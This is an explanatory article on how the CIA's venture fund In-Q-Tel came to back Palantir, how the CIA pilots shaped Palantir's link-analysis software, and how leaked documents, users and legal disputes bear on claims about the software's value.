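# In-Q-Tel's Early Investment in Palantir and Data Analysis in US Intelligence

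## The CIA's venture fund and its $2 million stake in Palantir

Palantir Technologies is an American software company. Its programs let intelligence officers, soldiers, police and corporate staff search many separate databases together and trace connections among people, places and events, a practice called link analysis. One of its earliest outside investors was In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture fund that the CIA set up in 1999 and that gets most of its money from US intelligence agencies. In the mid-2000s, In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in Palantir, which had no customers yet, and introduced the founders to CIA analysts who tried the software.

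Palantir was worth about $250 billion by the middle of 2025, and In-Q-Tel's small early stake has become famous as the company has grown. In-Q-Tel's admirers cite the stake as public money well spent, while Palantir's critics cite it as a sign that the CIA controlled the company from the start. Most of what the public knows about the deal comes from the people who made it, who spoke to journalists and student audiences years later, after Palantir had succeeded. Their accounts are good evidence of who met whom, but weaker evidence of how much the money mattered.

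### Why the CIA started a venture fund

In *Hitting the Books*, González (2022) traces the fund to Ruth David, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology in the late 1990s, who thought the agency was missing out on private companies' inventions, especially in Silicon Valley. In 1999, CIA director George Tenet set up a non-profit corporation with help from Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. It was first called Peleus. The Q in its later name, In-Q-Tel, refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond stories.

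Government purchasing rules were a large part of the problem. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who got the fund running, told German in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (2025) that small technology firms could not get into a system set up for big defense contractors. A fund outside the government could move faster and take more risks.

Gilman Louie, the fund's first chief executive, came from the video game business. In 2017 he described the fund's purpose as solving "the big data problem" and gave the example of Pearl Harbor, when the White House, naval intelligence, the ambassadors and the State Department each held a piece of the warning but nobody could put the pieces together. By his account, CIA leaders feared by 1998 that the same thing could happen with digital information. Some of his vocabulary is probably hindsight, but the worry about scattered information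 does seem to predate the September 11 attacks.

According to González, the CIA gave In-Q-Tel about $37 million in 2005 and nearly $94 million in 2014. The yearly sum is now around $100 million. In-Q-Tel is legally independent of the CIA, which started it, and works only for the federal government, but its work now extends well beyond the CIA. The news site Webindia123 (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office made In-Q-Tel a partner in moving commercial technology to the battlefield in the fall of 2026.

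An office inside the CIA compiles a list of the agency's technical problems, and In-Q-Tel looks for young companies that might solve them. Its specialists then question each company closely; one chief executive remembered a group of PhDs sitting in the office for two or three months. If they are satisfied, the fund buys a small, non-controlling stake, often with warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. In many deals, it also pays the company to adapt its product for an agency and test it there. In-Q-Tel usually gets a non-voting observer on the company's board.

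In a 2020 interview quoted in Sherwood News' *AI companies CIA is investing in*, George Hoyem, who ran the fund's investments, said a typical deal was $1 million to $4 million. Share purchases alone tend to be $1 million or less, and deals that include development work cost more. Hoyem said that 70 percent of investments reach a pilot, in which people inside the government try the company's technology, and that agencies adopt about half for real use. These are the fund's own figures, but they measure what it says it cares about. Steve Bowsher, the fund's current chief executive, told German that making money is not the primary goal.

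Before Palantir, In-Q-Tel had backed another link-analysis company, Systems Research and Development (SRD). The Las Vegas firm's software helped casinos work out when two records under different names belonged to the same person, or when a dealer and a gambler had an undisclosed connection. Tenet later spoke of taking the technology that Las Vegas used against corrupt card players and using it against terrorists. Business Executives for National Security, a group that reviewed In-Q-Tel at Congress's request in 2001, was broadly positive about the fund but found that the CIA was slow to adopt what the fund delivered.

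### Clues in separate databases

Specialists had complained that US intelligence agencies shared information poorly, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made this a national concern. The official commission on the attacks said that agencies had failed to connect the dots, partly because their capacity to share information was limited, according to Book Summaries' *The Philosopher in the Valley*, a digest of Michael Steinberger's 2025 biography of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. An analyst at one agency often could not search another agency's files, or even find out what they contained.

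Software could fix only some of this. Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012), the most detailed account of Palantir's early years, lists the other obstacles: legal limits on how the FBI and CIA worked cases together, rules on access to information about Americans, and a bureaucracy that rewarded people for guarding their territory. The article gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether Palantir's software could have stopped the attacks, but that answer holds only if someone had first removed all of those obstacles.

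In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, launched the government's own attempt at a technical fix, a program called Total Information Awareness (TIA). DARPA wanted better software for joining and searching the government's existing databases. It also wanted to use the software on private records such as airline reservations, credit-card data, and phone and e-mail logs. The hypothesis was that computers could help analysts pick out a few terrorists from a large, mostly innocent population, which no existing technology could do. The plan would protect privacy to some extent by encrypting information about Americans and placing legal controls on analysts.

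John Poindexter, the retired admiral in charge, had been thinking about computers and counterterrorism since serving on the White House National Security Council staff in the early 1980s. He had also been an architect of the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and pass the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. A vast search of private records was hard to defend in public with him as its director. Congress stopped the funding in late 2003 over civil liberties concerns.

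### From PayPal to a prototype

Palantir's founders came to the same problem through online payments. Peter Thiel had helped start PayPal, which by 2001 was losing millions of dollars a month to fraud. Banks and card companies relied on algorithms that flagged suspicious patterns, but these stopped working once thieves figured out what triggered them. PayPal's engineers instead built a tool for human investigators and named it IGOR, after a Ukrainian fraudster who had allegedly stolen $15 million to $20 million.

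Washingtonian describes how an investigator, often a former law-enforcement officer, would use such software. A payment between two people in the United States was probably safe, one between two people in Russia was a bit more suspicious, and one from the United States to Russia was a red flag. The investigator could then use the software to quickly map who else had dealt with the suspect accounts, and decide from experience whether this was a criminal ring.

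Thiel thought this might work on terrorists. The founders were Thiel, Karp, the PayPal engineer Nathan Gettings and two young Stanford programmers, Joe Lonsdale and Stephen Cohen. Karp, a friend of Thiel's from Stanford Law School with a German doctorate in social theory, was an odd choice to run a software company. A New Statesman review of Steinberger's book (2025) attributes the choice partly to Karp's gift for selling the company's vision. Sources differ on whether the company began in 2003 or 2004. In *Why we built Palantir*, Lonsdale remembers recruiting people in 2003 by talking about "man-machine symbiosis" and government computer projects that ran years late.

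Soon after the launch, Karp and Thiel sought out Poindexter. Richard Perle, a former chair of the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, arranged a meeting at his home. Poindexter told them the idea was interesting and admired the look of an early mockup. Washingtonian reported "striking similarities" between Palantir and TIA, and both did set out to find terrorists by searching large stores of data from different sources. But the meeting is weak evidence that Palantir was TIA under another name. Poindexter recalls encouraging the founders, and Karp describes him as one of many experts they consulted. Neither account suggests that money or software changed hands.

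Palantir's founders struggled to raise money. Silicon Valley's venture firms wanted consumer companies, and several warned the founders against working with the government at all. Sequoia Capital had been an early investor in PayPal, but its partner Michael Moritz spent most of the meeting doodling, by Karp's account in Briefly's *From CIA cash to local police*, which quotes from Steinberger's book. A partner at another firm also turned them down, but suggested they try In-Q-Tel if they were set on working with the government.

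Cohen, then 22, spent the next eight weeks with another cofounder building a prototype to show Louie. They worked and slept in an old PayPal office. Cohen later admitted that a prototype made in such a hurry needs some "fireworks" to cover for the parts that do not exist yet. Louie, a former game designer, liked it and joked that they had a future in video games if counterterrorism did not work out. This was high praise for the interface. According to the digest of Steinberger's book, the interface design and the engineers' approach to solving problems impressed In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel was backing a demonstration and the people who had built it, before anyone had shown that the software could find a terrorist.

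### How much, and when

Washingtonian puts the investment at "reportedly about $2 million". The encyclopedia entry *Palantir Technologies* on doc.surf, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives the same figure, but the digest of Steinberger's biography gives $1.25 million. None of these sources breaks its figure down. In-Q-Tel's deals often combine a purchase of shares with payment for development work, so the $1.25 million may be the first part of the $2 million, but that is a guess. Either amount would be ordinary for the fund.

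Reports also give two figures for Palantir's startup costs. According to doc.surf, the Wall Street Journal put the initial cost at $30 million, most of which Thiel and his venture fund paid. Karp told Washingtonian that investors spent nearly $40 million before the company had any revenue.

| Early costs | If In-Q-Tel paid $2 million | If In-Q-Tel paid $1.25 million |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million (doc.surf) | 6.7% | 4.2% |
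| $40 million (Karp, in Washingtonian) | 5.0% | 3.1% |

The commonly reported $2 million would make In-Q-Tel's contribution roughly 5 to 7 percent of Palantir's early funding. Its ownership share may have been different, since that would depend on the price it paid per share.

How much Thiel contributed is unclear. Palantir raised $7.5 million in June 2006 and $10.5 million that November, in rounds led by the investment firms Oakhouse Partners and REV. That $18 million is more than half of the $30 million that is said to have come mostly from Thiel and his fund. Both accounts could be true if Thiel's fund also invested heavily in those rounds, or if the $30 million covers a different period. Either way, private money paid for most of the early work.

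Accounts of the deal date it to 2004, 2005 or 2006. Louie presumably saw the prototype before January 2006, when Amit Yoran took over from him as In-Q-Tel's chief executive. Karp's team was still visiting venture firms in 2004. According to Washingtonian, the founders flew back and forth to Washington for three years afterwards and still had no government contract as mid-2008 approached, which also suggests a date of about 2005. In *The Path to Palantir*, a talk at Stanford that February, Cohen (2013) looked back over "the last eight years", which would start in about 2005. The most likely sequence is a demonstration in late 2004 or 2005, possibly with a later payment in 2006.

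If the money was a small part of the total, the case for In-Q-Tel's importance has to rest on other benefits, most obviously access to working analysts, which Washingtonian calls more crucial than the cash. The fund's backing may also have helped Palantir's reputation. The founder of Oculis Labs, a computer security start-up, told Fortune in *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013) that In-Q-Tel's backing puts "a little halo around the company" and makes government clients more comfortable.

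In-Q-Tel says that commercial investors put in around $40 for every dollar of its own. Palantir's ratio was about 19 to 1 by Karp's figure, and much of that money came from Thiel, who needed no signal from the CIA to invest. The outside rounds of 2006 fit better with the idea that In-Q-Tel's backing attracts other investors, since they probably came after its decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they came because of it.

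In Palantir's early years, In-Q-Tel could not run the company, because it held only a minority stake and had no vote on the board. Palantir refused board seats to its investors, including In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel could still have had a board observer, and a customer can influence a product without owning any of the company.

### What the fund got back, and who else could gain

In-Q-Tel's return on Palantir has not been reported. The fund would not discuss its numbers with German, who estimated from tax disclosures that it had invested at least $1.8 billion in total since 1999. The return on Palantir can't be estimated without knowing the size of the stake and when it was sold. A 0.1% stake, for example, would have been worth $2.5 million in early 2012, at the highest estimate of Palantir's value then, and $250 million in mid-2025.

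González thinks In-Q-Tel's most profitable investment was probably Keyhole, the mapping company that Google bought in 2004 and turned into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel is known to have sold 5,636 Google shares from that deal, worth roughly $2 million at the time. If that was close to its total return, even a modest gain on Palantir would have been larger.

In 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had financial connections to companies that the fund had backed. Szoldra's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* summarizes the Journal's findings that a trustee had a financial stake of some kind in at least 17 investments, and that in three a trustee sat on the boards of both In-Q-Tel and the company. In-Q-Tel's employees could also profit, through a fund that let them invest alongside their employer. Szoldra names no trustee with an interest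 in Palantir, so the criticism applies to how In-Q-Tel chooses companies in general, not to this deal in particular.

In-Q-Tel answered that trustees must disclose their ties to the fund and to the CIA, and must stay out of reviews and votes on the companies concerned. It added that conflicts are hard to avoid because finding the best technology takes people with deep connections in the industry. That point is fair, but a trustee with a stake in a company may still recommend it, and the staff who review the company presumably give weight to a trustee's recommendation. Outsiders can't easily check how well the rules work, since some of the fund's investments are secret.

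Gordon responded to complaints about the chief executive's $2 million salary by saying that the head of Northrop Grumman, a large defense contractor, makes far more, and that reporters ignore what exists because of the fund. His argument is about value for money and does not address the complaint about trustees, which would stand even if every investment had turned out as well as Palantir.

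## The CIA pilots and the software they shaped

In-Q-Tel gave Palantir's founders access to intelligence agencies that they could not have gotten on their own. In a 2009 Wall Street Journal report, Gorman describes Karp's first meeting at a spy agency, which took place in 2005 and which Karp won't name. He showed officials a prototype that followed two hypothetical terrorism suspects through their travel and money transfers. No one at the company had clearance for classified work or had ever worked with an intelligence agency, but the demonstration interested the officials, and In-Q-Tel arranged for Palantir's engineers to meet analysts directly.

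### Two weeks at a time

According to Gorman, the engineers returned to Washington every other week for about two years, each time with a new version based on the analysts' requests. Cohen remembers a government host introducing him as "Mr. Two Weeks" because he could supposedly build anything in two weeks. He learned more from watching which parts of the software analysts used and where they looked than from asking them what they wanted.

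Karp told Washingtonian that he and Cohen had more than 300 meetings with likely users, most of them low-ranking. The number is believable. With a trip every two weeks, 300 meetings would be about six per trip over two years, or about four over the three years Washingtonian reports.

It is harder to tell how much the analysts shaped the software. The available details suggest that they reacted to unfinished versions and Palantir's engineers wrote the code. The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel's Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* (2017) goes further, concluding that the intelligence agencies "actually helped build the software". It quotes a leaked presentation about "iterative collaboration" between Palantir's computer scientists and analysts from various agencies over nearly three years.

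Some features do seem to go back to those reactions. Analysts wanted to search their own databases and find out what colleagues in other agencies had, while the agencies needed to keep out anyone without the right clearance. Palantir built its access controls to meet both demands. In leaked notes on a demonstration in late 2008, staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recorded a smaller example (GCHQ, 2017). Users could drag data from one window to another, but the windows did not update each other automatically. Palantir had chosen this after working with users, who liked to study something closely in one window while they looked for data in another.

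The CIA also let Palantir install its software in the agency's counterterrorism center, on a network that carried highly classified intelligence, and demonstrate it with some of that intelligence. An unnamed government official told Washingtonian that the company worked there for several months without pay and convinced the CIA that its technology worked as claimed. This was a much harder test than a demonstration with made-up suspects. But the official is the only source for this account and gave no figures for what the analysts found or how much time they saved. Palantir ran other trials in Washington too, and executives told Gorman that its work there had grown from eight pilots to more than 50 projects in the two years before her 2009 report.

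Palantir later created a job based on this way of working, the forward-deployed engineer, who adapts the software at the customer's site. The fullest description is in *Reflections on Palantir*, by an engineer who joined in 2015 and stayed for eight years. These engineers typically spent three or four days a week in the customer's offices and wrote whatever code solved the problem quickly, even if it was messy. A separate product team then rebuilt the useful parts so that Palantir could sell them elsewhere. Lonsdale describes the same process.

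Neither of them traces the job directly to the CIA pilots, but it closely resembles the work done in them. The main difference is that Cohen flew home to write his code. An engineer who stays can work with the customer's real data, which matters a lot when the data can't leave the building.

Much of the work was getting access to the data. Some companies bought a pilot of 8 to 12 weeks, and the engineers spent nearly all of it negotiating with the people who controlled the databases, then rushed in the last week to have something to show. Building to order also requires deciding whose requests come first, and GCHQ's staff wondered what would happen to an agency with 100 users once another agency with 10,000 had bought the software.

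### Who paid first

The CIA was certainly an early user of Palantir's software. Accounts of the company often call the agency its first customer, but it may not have been the first to pay. According to Washingtonian, Palantir had no revenue as mid-2008 approached. Karp would not name the agency that then signed the first contract, and the magazine's sources disagreed about it. It was probably either the CIA or a Defense Department group that worked against improvised bombs and their makers. Gorman's report is consistent with either, since both the CIA and the Pentagon were using the software by 2009. Pentagon analysts had used it to work out that bombers were setting off devices with garage-door openers.

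The date is also somewhat uncertain. Cohen says the first customers asked to see the office before closing the deal, so he bought as many Ikea desks as his employees could assemble in 24 hours. When the officials arrived at 9 a.m. and asked why the desks were empty, he told them that Silicon Valley wasn't awake yet. The founders had hired only a handful of full-time staff by then. But GCHQ's notes from late 2008 put Palantir at about 150 employees, and the company had opened a Washington office in 2007. Palantir is unlikely to have grown that much in a few months, so either the visit happened well before mid-2008 or one of the accounts is wrong.

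Public records don't settle the matter. In October 2013, Gulledge filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *CIA Contracts with Palantir*, for the CIA's contracts with Palantir's Virginia office over the previous five years. The CIA answered that it had no responsive documents, but the request did not cover Palantir's California headquarters, and the five-year period began in October 2008, probably after the first contract.

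The earliest sales figures come from federal purchasing schedules, which let agencies buy goods and services without a lengthy contracting process. Palantir sold nearly $1.2 million this way in fiscal year 2008, $5.8 million in 2009 and $7.4 million in 2010. If Washingtonian means the federal fiscal year, fiscal 2008 ended in September 2008, only a few months after the supposed first contract. According to GCHQ's notes, a trial cost about $190,000 and included licenses for 12 processor cores, a year of support, 90 hours of integration work and basic training for 15 people. The 2008 figure is still plausible, since six such trials would cost about $1.1 million.

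The schedule figures leave out government sales through other types of contract, which could easily include a secret purchase by the CIA. They also leave out sales to banks and other private customers. Washingtonian puts Palantir's total earnings for 2011 at just over $250 million, so the schedules are a better guide to when the government business began growing quickly than to its size.

### From scattered records to one picture

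The evidence on how the software worked is better than the evidence on who bought it first. GCHQ's notes describe the late 2008 version, and Palantir's *Back-End Application Overview*, a chapter of a user manual with a 2013 copyright date, describes a later one.

Records can enter the software in several ways. An analyst can paste in a field report and mark the names and phone numbers in it, or open a spreadsheet and have the software infer what each column contains. An administrator can connect an entire database. Text-analysis programs from other companies can also pick out people and places in documents automatically.

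The software then turns the records into objects, properties and links. An object is a thing, such as a person, a document or a meeting. A property is an attribute of an object, such as a person's eye color, and a link is a relationship between two objects, such as a friendship. Palantir calls this scheme an ontology. Analysts who use it don't need to know how each database arranges its tables, and each customer can have its own ontology. A police force might have objects for suspects, arrests and defense attorneys, while a military unit might have objects for combatants, battles and enemy camps.

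Palantir applied for a patent on this part of the software in November 2006, in the middle of the pilots. In *Creating data in a data store using a dynamic ontology*, Jain, McGrew and Gettings (2011) start from the problem that a typical database has a fixed structure, which is very disruptive to change later. They thought a fixed structure suited intelligence analysis badly because the kinds of incoming data keep changing. In their design, users define the types of objects and properties, and give each type of property a set of parsers, which are rules for converting incoming text into the right form. The software tries the rules in turn until one matches. For example, one rule might recognize "Smith, John" and another "John Smith", and both would fill in the same two fields.

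The same person may still appear in several databases under different spellings. In the 2008 version, an analyst who thought two objects belonged together could drag one onto the other, and the software then gave step-by-step prompts to complete the merge. In GCHQ's example, a phone number becomes an attribute of a person. If nobody knew whose number it was, the software could create a placeholder person, and analysts could add details as they found them. An analyst who wrongly merges the records of two men with the same name links each man to the other's associates.

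A single search box covers the current investigation, Palantir's own data store and outside databases. An optional component called Raptor searches the outside databases and converts what it finds into objects. Searches can also match names that sound alike but are spelled differently. The results appear on a map, on a timeline or as a graph in which lines connect the objects. The software can find the shortest chain between two people in the graph, or calculate who is most central to a network.

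The September 11 hijackers' plane tickets show how these steps fit together. After the attacks, investigators found that five hijackers had booked with the same phone number as the ringleader, Mohamed Atta. Two used the same frequent-flier number, and five gave one of two shared addresses, according to Gorman.

Suppose Atta was already a suspect and an analyst could search the bookings. The software would turn each passenger into a person object, with the phone number, frequent-flier number and address as properties. A search for Atta's phone number would bring up five more people, and searches for their addresses and frequent-flier numbers might add others. The graph would show the phone number in the middle with six people around it. A timeline would show all their flights on the same morning.

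The example depends heavily on having a suspect to start from. Without one, the analyst could look for every phone number that appears on several bookings, but most of those numbers would belong to families, companies and travel agents. The analyst would also need the airlines' records, which were among the private data that Total Information Awareness was intended to search.

### Who may see what

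Gorman found that many older search tools could block an analyst from a file because one detail in it was classified above the analyst's clearance. Palantir put all sensitive data in an object's properties and recorded the source of each property. Administrators then set permissions for each source, choosing from five levels. In the manual's example, a man called Mike Fikri has a phone number from one source and an email address from another. A user with access to only the first source sees the phone number but not the email address.

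| Permission | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Discovery | Find out through a search that the data exists |
| Read | Read the data as well |
| Write | Change or delete the data as well |
| Owner | Change the permissions of the source as well |

The discovery level is especially useful to intelligence agencies. An FBI analyst could learn that the CIA has information about a suspect without seeing the information itself, and then ask for it.

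This is item-level access control in practice, but its precision depends on how administrators divide the sources. If the phone number and the email address came from the same source, a user would normally see both or neither. Agencies may also keep separate copies of the same data, and a permission changed in one copy must then be changed in the others. Landau, Ducott and Garrod (2014) patented a way for one database to send such changes to another in *Techniques for replicating changes to access control lists on investigative analysis data*.

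According to *Reflections on Palantir*, these controls also helped the engineers get data. Some people who refused to share their databases were protecting their own importance, but others had real security concerns, and the controls gave them a reason to agree.

The audit trail records what each user does. Washingtonian reports that it covers what users read, whether they handled it properly and whether they changed it. The technical sources mostly confirm the part about changes. Palantir's manual describes a stored history of every change to an object, and GCHQ's staff noted that the 2008 version kept snapshots of "what we knew when". An analyst can return to an earlier point and try another line of inquiry without losing the first, and a supervisor can see what the evidence looked like when someone made a decision. The manual's chapter does not mention a log of searches or of data that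 users only viewed, which an investigator would need to catch an officer who looks up a neighbor and changes nothing. The chapter is only an overview, so such a log may well have existed.

### Why Palantir left the judgment to analysts

Palantir's founders chose intelligence augmentation, in which software helps people explore data, over automated data mining, in which software itself looks for suspicious patterns. One reason was that thieves had learned to get around fixed rules at PayPal. Cohen gave a more general reason in his 2013 talk, arguing that computers are bad at framing problems and find patterns well only when the problem is narrow and well understood. Intelligence data is sparse and scattered, and people often sense a connection before they can explain it. He added that this was true "at least for now".

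Palantir automated much of the preparation but left it to a person to decide who was a suspect. The software guessed what spreadsheet columns contained, ran stored queries that picked up new records as they arrived, and calculated who was central to a network.

A stronger argument against automated detection is that terrorists are extremely rare. In a made-up example, a country of 300 million people has 1,000 terrorist plotters, and a test is right 99 percent of the time for plotters and innocent people alike. The test catches 990 of the plotters, but it also flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 3 million innocent people. Only about one in 3,000 of the people flagged is a plotter. Even if the test wrongly flagged just one innocent person in 10,000, it would still raise about 30,000 false alarms, or about 30 for every plotter it caught.

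People who favor automated detection can answer that a flag could just decide who gets a closer look, and that several tests in a row would shrink the list quickly. If three tests were each 99 percent accurate and their errors were independent, all three would flag about 970 plotters and 300 innocent people. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. An innocent person who often sends money abroad may also travel and phone abroad a lot, and so be flagged by all three tests for the same reason. There are also few past plots from which to build or check such tests, whereas a payments company sees new fraud every day.

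Another answer is to test fewer people. If 100 of 10,000 associates of known suspects were plotters, the same 99 percent test would flag 99 of them and 99 innocent people. This seems to me the best argument for automation, and it requires link analysis to find the 10,000.

Augmentation also has weaknesses. An analyst who works outward from known suspects will miss a plotter with no connection to any of them, whom an automated search might find. Analysts' hunches also produce false alarms, and nobody has published an error rate for them. The damage from these false alarms is limited mostly because a person can look into far fewer people than a computer can.

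### A contest on invented data

Outsiders could see the software at work in the 2008 challenge of VAST, a visual analytics conference, where teams used their tools to solve puzzles with invented data. *Advancing User-Centered Evaluation of Visual Analytic Environments through Contests* (Costello, Grinstein and colleagues, 2009) presents the contests as a substitute for testing software on real intelligence work, which is hard to do because analysts have little time and their data is secret.

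The US intelligence community sponsored the four problems in the 2008 VAST Challenge, which concerned a fictional religious group called the Paraiso movement. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's data page, *IEEE VAST 2008 Challenge*, describes two of them. In one, teams had to work out the social relationships among people who had edited a Wikipedia page about the movement. The other used records of migrants leaving an island by boat and required analysis across place and time. *Grand challenge award* (Payne, Solomon and colleagues, 2008) describes how Palantir's team explored the data with its software. The team won a Grand Challenge award for interactive visual analytics.

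The award is decent evidence that skilled users could take several kinds of data from import to conclusions. It is weaker evidence that the software could find real terrorists, because the organizers of a contest decide what there is to find, while an intelligence analyst often doesn't know whether there is a plot. The Intercept quotes one of the team's conclusions, that the movement was prone to violence because its manifesto drew on Che Guevara, Leon Trotsky and other revolutionaries. That may be a fair inference in a puzzle, but in real life the same reasoning would cast suspicion on many peaceful people. The team was also Palantir's own, so the result can't show how well an ordinary analyst would have done after basic training.

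## What leaked documents and users say about its value, and how AI was added

GCHQ sent delegates to the 2008 conference where Palantir's team won its award. Their classified report is among the files that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The Intercept published it in 2017. The delegates called the software "extremely sophisticated and mature" and thought GCHQ would need an enormous effort to build anything as good. They also worried about the cost and about becoming "utterly dependent on a commercial product".

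### What GCHQ's analysts reported

GCHQ adopted the software anyway. By 2011 one of its cyber teams had reviewed 14 systems, including ones from Lockheed Martin and from Detica, a subsidiary of the British defense contractor BAE Systems, and picked Palantir's. This review is the nearest thing to a comparison in the leaked files. But The Intercept gives no criteria or scores from it, so it shows which system the team preferred but not how much better that system was.

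The team presented its choice to the NSA with testimonials from analysts. One had used Palantir that morning to go through three days of activity, instead of working directly in XKEYSCORE, the NSA's search tool for intercepted internet traffic. The analyst wrote that it "reduced the initial analysis time by at least 50%". Another called Palantir the best tool they had ever worked with.

The first testimonial is more useful than most because it includes a specific task and an alternative, but it is still weak evidence. The team had already chosen the software and was picking quotes for a slide, so it was unlikely to quote analysts who disliked it. Nobody seems to have timed the work or checked whether the faster analysis missed anything. The time saving also applies only to the initial analysis. If that stage takes a quarter of an investigation, halving it shortens the whole by an eighth.

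A tool called XKEYSCORE Helper connected XKEYSCORE to Palantir. In The Intercept's example, an analyst could have XKEYSCORE search its enormous store of intercepted data for every internet address in Moscow and Tehran that had visited a certain website. The helper then moved the much smaller set of results into Palantir, where the analyst could look for connections among the addresses or plot them on a map.

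A GCHQ committee worried in 2011 that the software gave analysts more chances to go down "too many analytical paths" and lose sight of the question they had been asked to answer. The committee suggested hiding some buttons and features until an analyst had the skill to use them. Software that lets people explore freely has this drawback, which wouldn't show up in a testimonial about one morning's work.

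### Before and after at West Point

Analysts at the US Military Academy at West Point came closer to testing Palantir's value. According to Gorman, they studied nearly 700 al-Qaeda documents that the military had recovered in Iraq, including hundreds of personnel records. They first analyzed the documents without Palantir and wrote a report on foreign fighters who paid Syrian middlemen to get them into Iraq as suicide bombers. Then they analyzed the documents again with Palantir.

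The second analysis found many Syrian networks, not one. It profiled the main coordinators and detailed what they charged. Saudi fighters paid the most, at $1,088. A US official said such details helped local police break up some of the rings.

People usually find more the second time they read something, and the analysts already knew the documents and had more hours to spend on them. A fairer test would have given two similar teams the same documents and the same number of hours, given Palantir to only one of them, and had a third group judge the findings. The study does show that the software could help produce detailed, usable results from real intelligence, which the 2008 contest could not.

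After cartel gunmen killed a US immigration and customs agent in Mexico in 2011, investigators used Palantir to connect reports on the cartels, and police in several countries arrested 676 people. The huge effort that followed the agent's murder also contributed a lot to the arrests. Officials told Washingtonian that work which would have taken months took days. The government then bought licenses for 1,150 investigators and analysts at $7.5 million a year without asking some of Palantir's competitors to bid. It said three other products analysts had tried had all failed, but officials who want to skip competitive bidding have a reason to criticize the alternatives.

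By early 2012, some other current and former officials were complaining that the software struggled with extremely large databases and that preparing data for it took a lot of time. These complaints are anonymous and include no measurements, so they are no stronger as evidence than the praise. But the complaint about large databases fits GCHQ's practice of searching in XKEYSCORE and moving only the results.

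The second complaint affects how to read every claim about time saved, because an analyst who arrives after a database has been prepared sees only the saving. If preparation takes 400 hours and the software then saves two hours per investigation, the agency doesn't recover that time until its 200th investigation.

### The Army's shelved evaluations

The US Army had a rival to Palantir, the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS-A), which Raytheon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and others built to combine battlefield intelligence on one platform. It had cost nearly $6 billion over 16 years, and soldiers complained that it was hard to use and kept crashing. Brill (2017), in *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle*, counts 28 urgent requests for Palantir from units in the field over four years.

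A 2012 draft report by the Army's test command found that 96 percent of the personnel using Palantir considered it effective and easy to use, and recommended installing more servers. Someone then ordered the copies destroyed, and a new version left out the praise and the recommendation. In 2013 the Army asked MITRE, a government contractor, for an independent evaluation. MITRE's draft was mostly positive and found that Palantir could work with DCGS-A's databases, which the Army had denied. The Army canceled the study before MITRE issued a report.

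The 96 percent figure comes from a survey of people who already used Palantir, many of them in units that had asked for it, and the fact that the report was buried doesn't prove its findings. The same command had separately judged that DCGS-A had "poor reliability", which makes the contrast between the two systems more meaningful. But Brill's account, which runs to early 2017, includes no trial in which similar teams did the same tasks on both systems.

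Palantir sued in 2016, and that October a federal judge ordered the Army to restart its bidding process. A 1994 law required the Army to consider commercial products before paying for custom development, and the judge found that it had not done so properly. She did not find that it had acted in bad faith. The ruling is little evidence of the software's quality, because she was not deciding which system worked better.

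Brill sides firmly with Palantir and discloses a friendship with David Boies, whose law firm represented the company. The Army's best reply was that Palantir's salespeople had prompted the requests from the field, and Brill concedes that this was often true. This weakens the requests as independent evidence, although officers who had seen the software fail would have had little reason to sign them.

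### Friction with the CIA and the NSA

Palantir's relations with its original users were worse than its reputation suggested. BuzzFeed News obtained a video of an August 2015 meeting in which Karp told staff that the CIA was "recalcitrant" and might not like the company (*Palantir's Relationship With The Intelligence Community Has Been Worse Than You'd Think*). Much of the tension came from publicity about Palantir's work for the agency. After a Forbes article in 2013, the CIA considered canceling its contract but decided that the software would be too hard to replace, one person with direct knowledge of the discussion told BuzzFeed News.

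The CIA's decision to keep using Palantir despite its annoyance is better evidence of the software's value than praise on a slide, but the agency may have stayed because switching was too hard. By 2013 its analysts had presumably spent years merging records and drawing links in the software, and all of that work would have had to move to any replacement. GCHQ's delegates had worried about this kind of dependence in 2008. The decision shows that the software had become important to the CIA's work, but not that the agency would have chosen it again if it were starting over.

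The NSA never depended on Palantir to the same extent. Two people told BuzzFeed News that the company did some pilot work there that never led to a full contract. The NSA had plenty of its own programmers. People familiar with the software also said it suited intelligence from human sources, the CIA's specialty, better than intercepted signals.

Palantir helped analyze data from the NSA's surveillance network, although the NSA itself was never a major customer. Most of the detailed evidence in the leaked files concerns Britain's GCHQ. Allied agencies also used the NSA's XKEYSCORE system, so British analysts could load its results into Palantir without the NSA buying the software. The files also mention Palantir tools on an internal NSA reference site, which is consistent with the NSA having run pilots.

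Karp gave another explanation in September 2025, when he said on a podcast that Palantir's protections for civil liberties were why "we could never get the NSA or the FBI to actually buy our product". The Intercept contrasted this claim with the Snowden files. What Karp said about the NSA roughly matches BuzzFeed News' reporting on the contract, but not on the reasons. His claim about the FBI conflicts with company documents that BuzzFeed News saw, which listed significant FBI business.

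### The bin Laden story

Palantir's most famous supposed success is helping to find Osama bin Laden, whom US forces killed in 2011. BuzzFeed News traced the story to one paragraph in Mark Bowden's 2012 book *The Finish*. Bowden wrote that Palantir had "elegantly accomplished" what an earlier government data project had attempted, and that its software would help make special forces "deadly effective hunters". He did not say in that paragraph that anyone had used the software to hunt for bin Laden.

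In early 2013 a Wall Street Journal columnist quoted the book and added that the technology "is known to have been key in locating bin Laden". Palantir posted the column on its website. Later that year Forbes opened its profile of Karp with the rumor, and other publications repeated it.

The story may still be partly true. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer, said that almost any contractor could probably claim some part in the operation. But if so, the story is nearly useless as evidence of what Palantir's software added. The claim also irritated CIA staff, who knew how many people had taken part.

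### Language models on the same data

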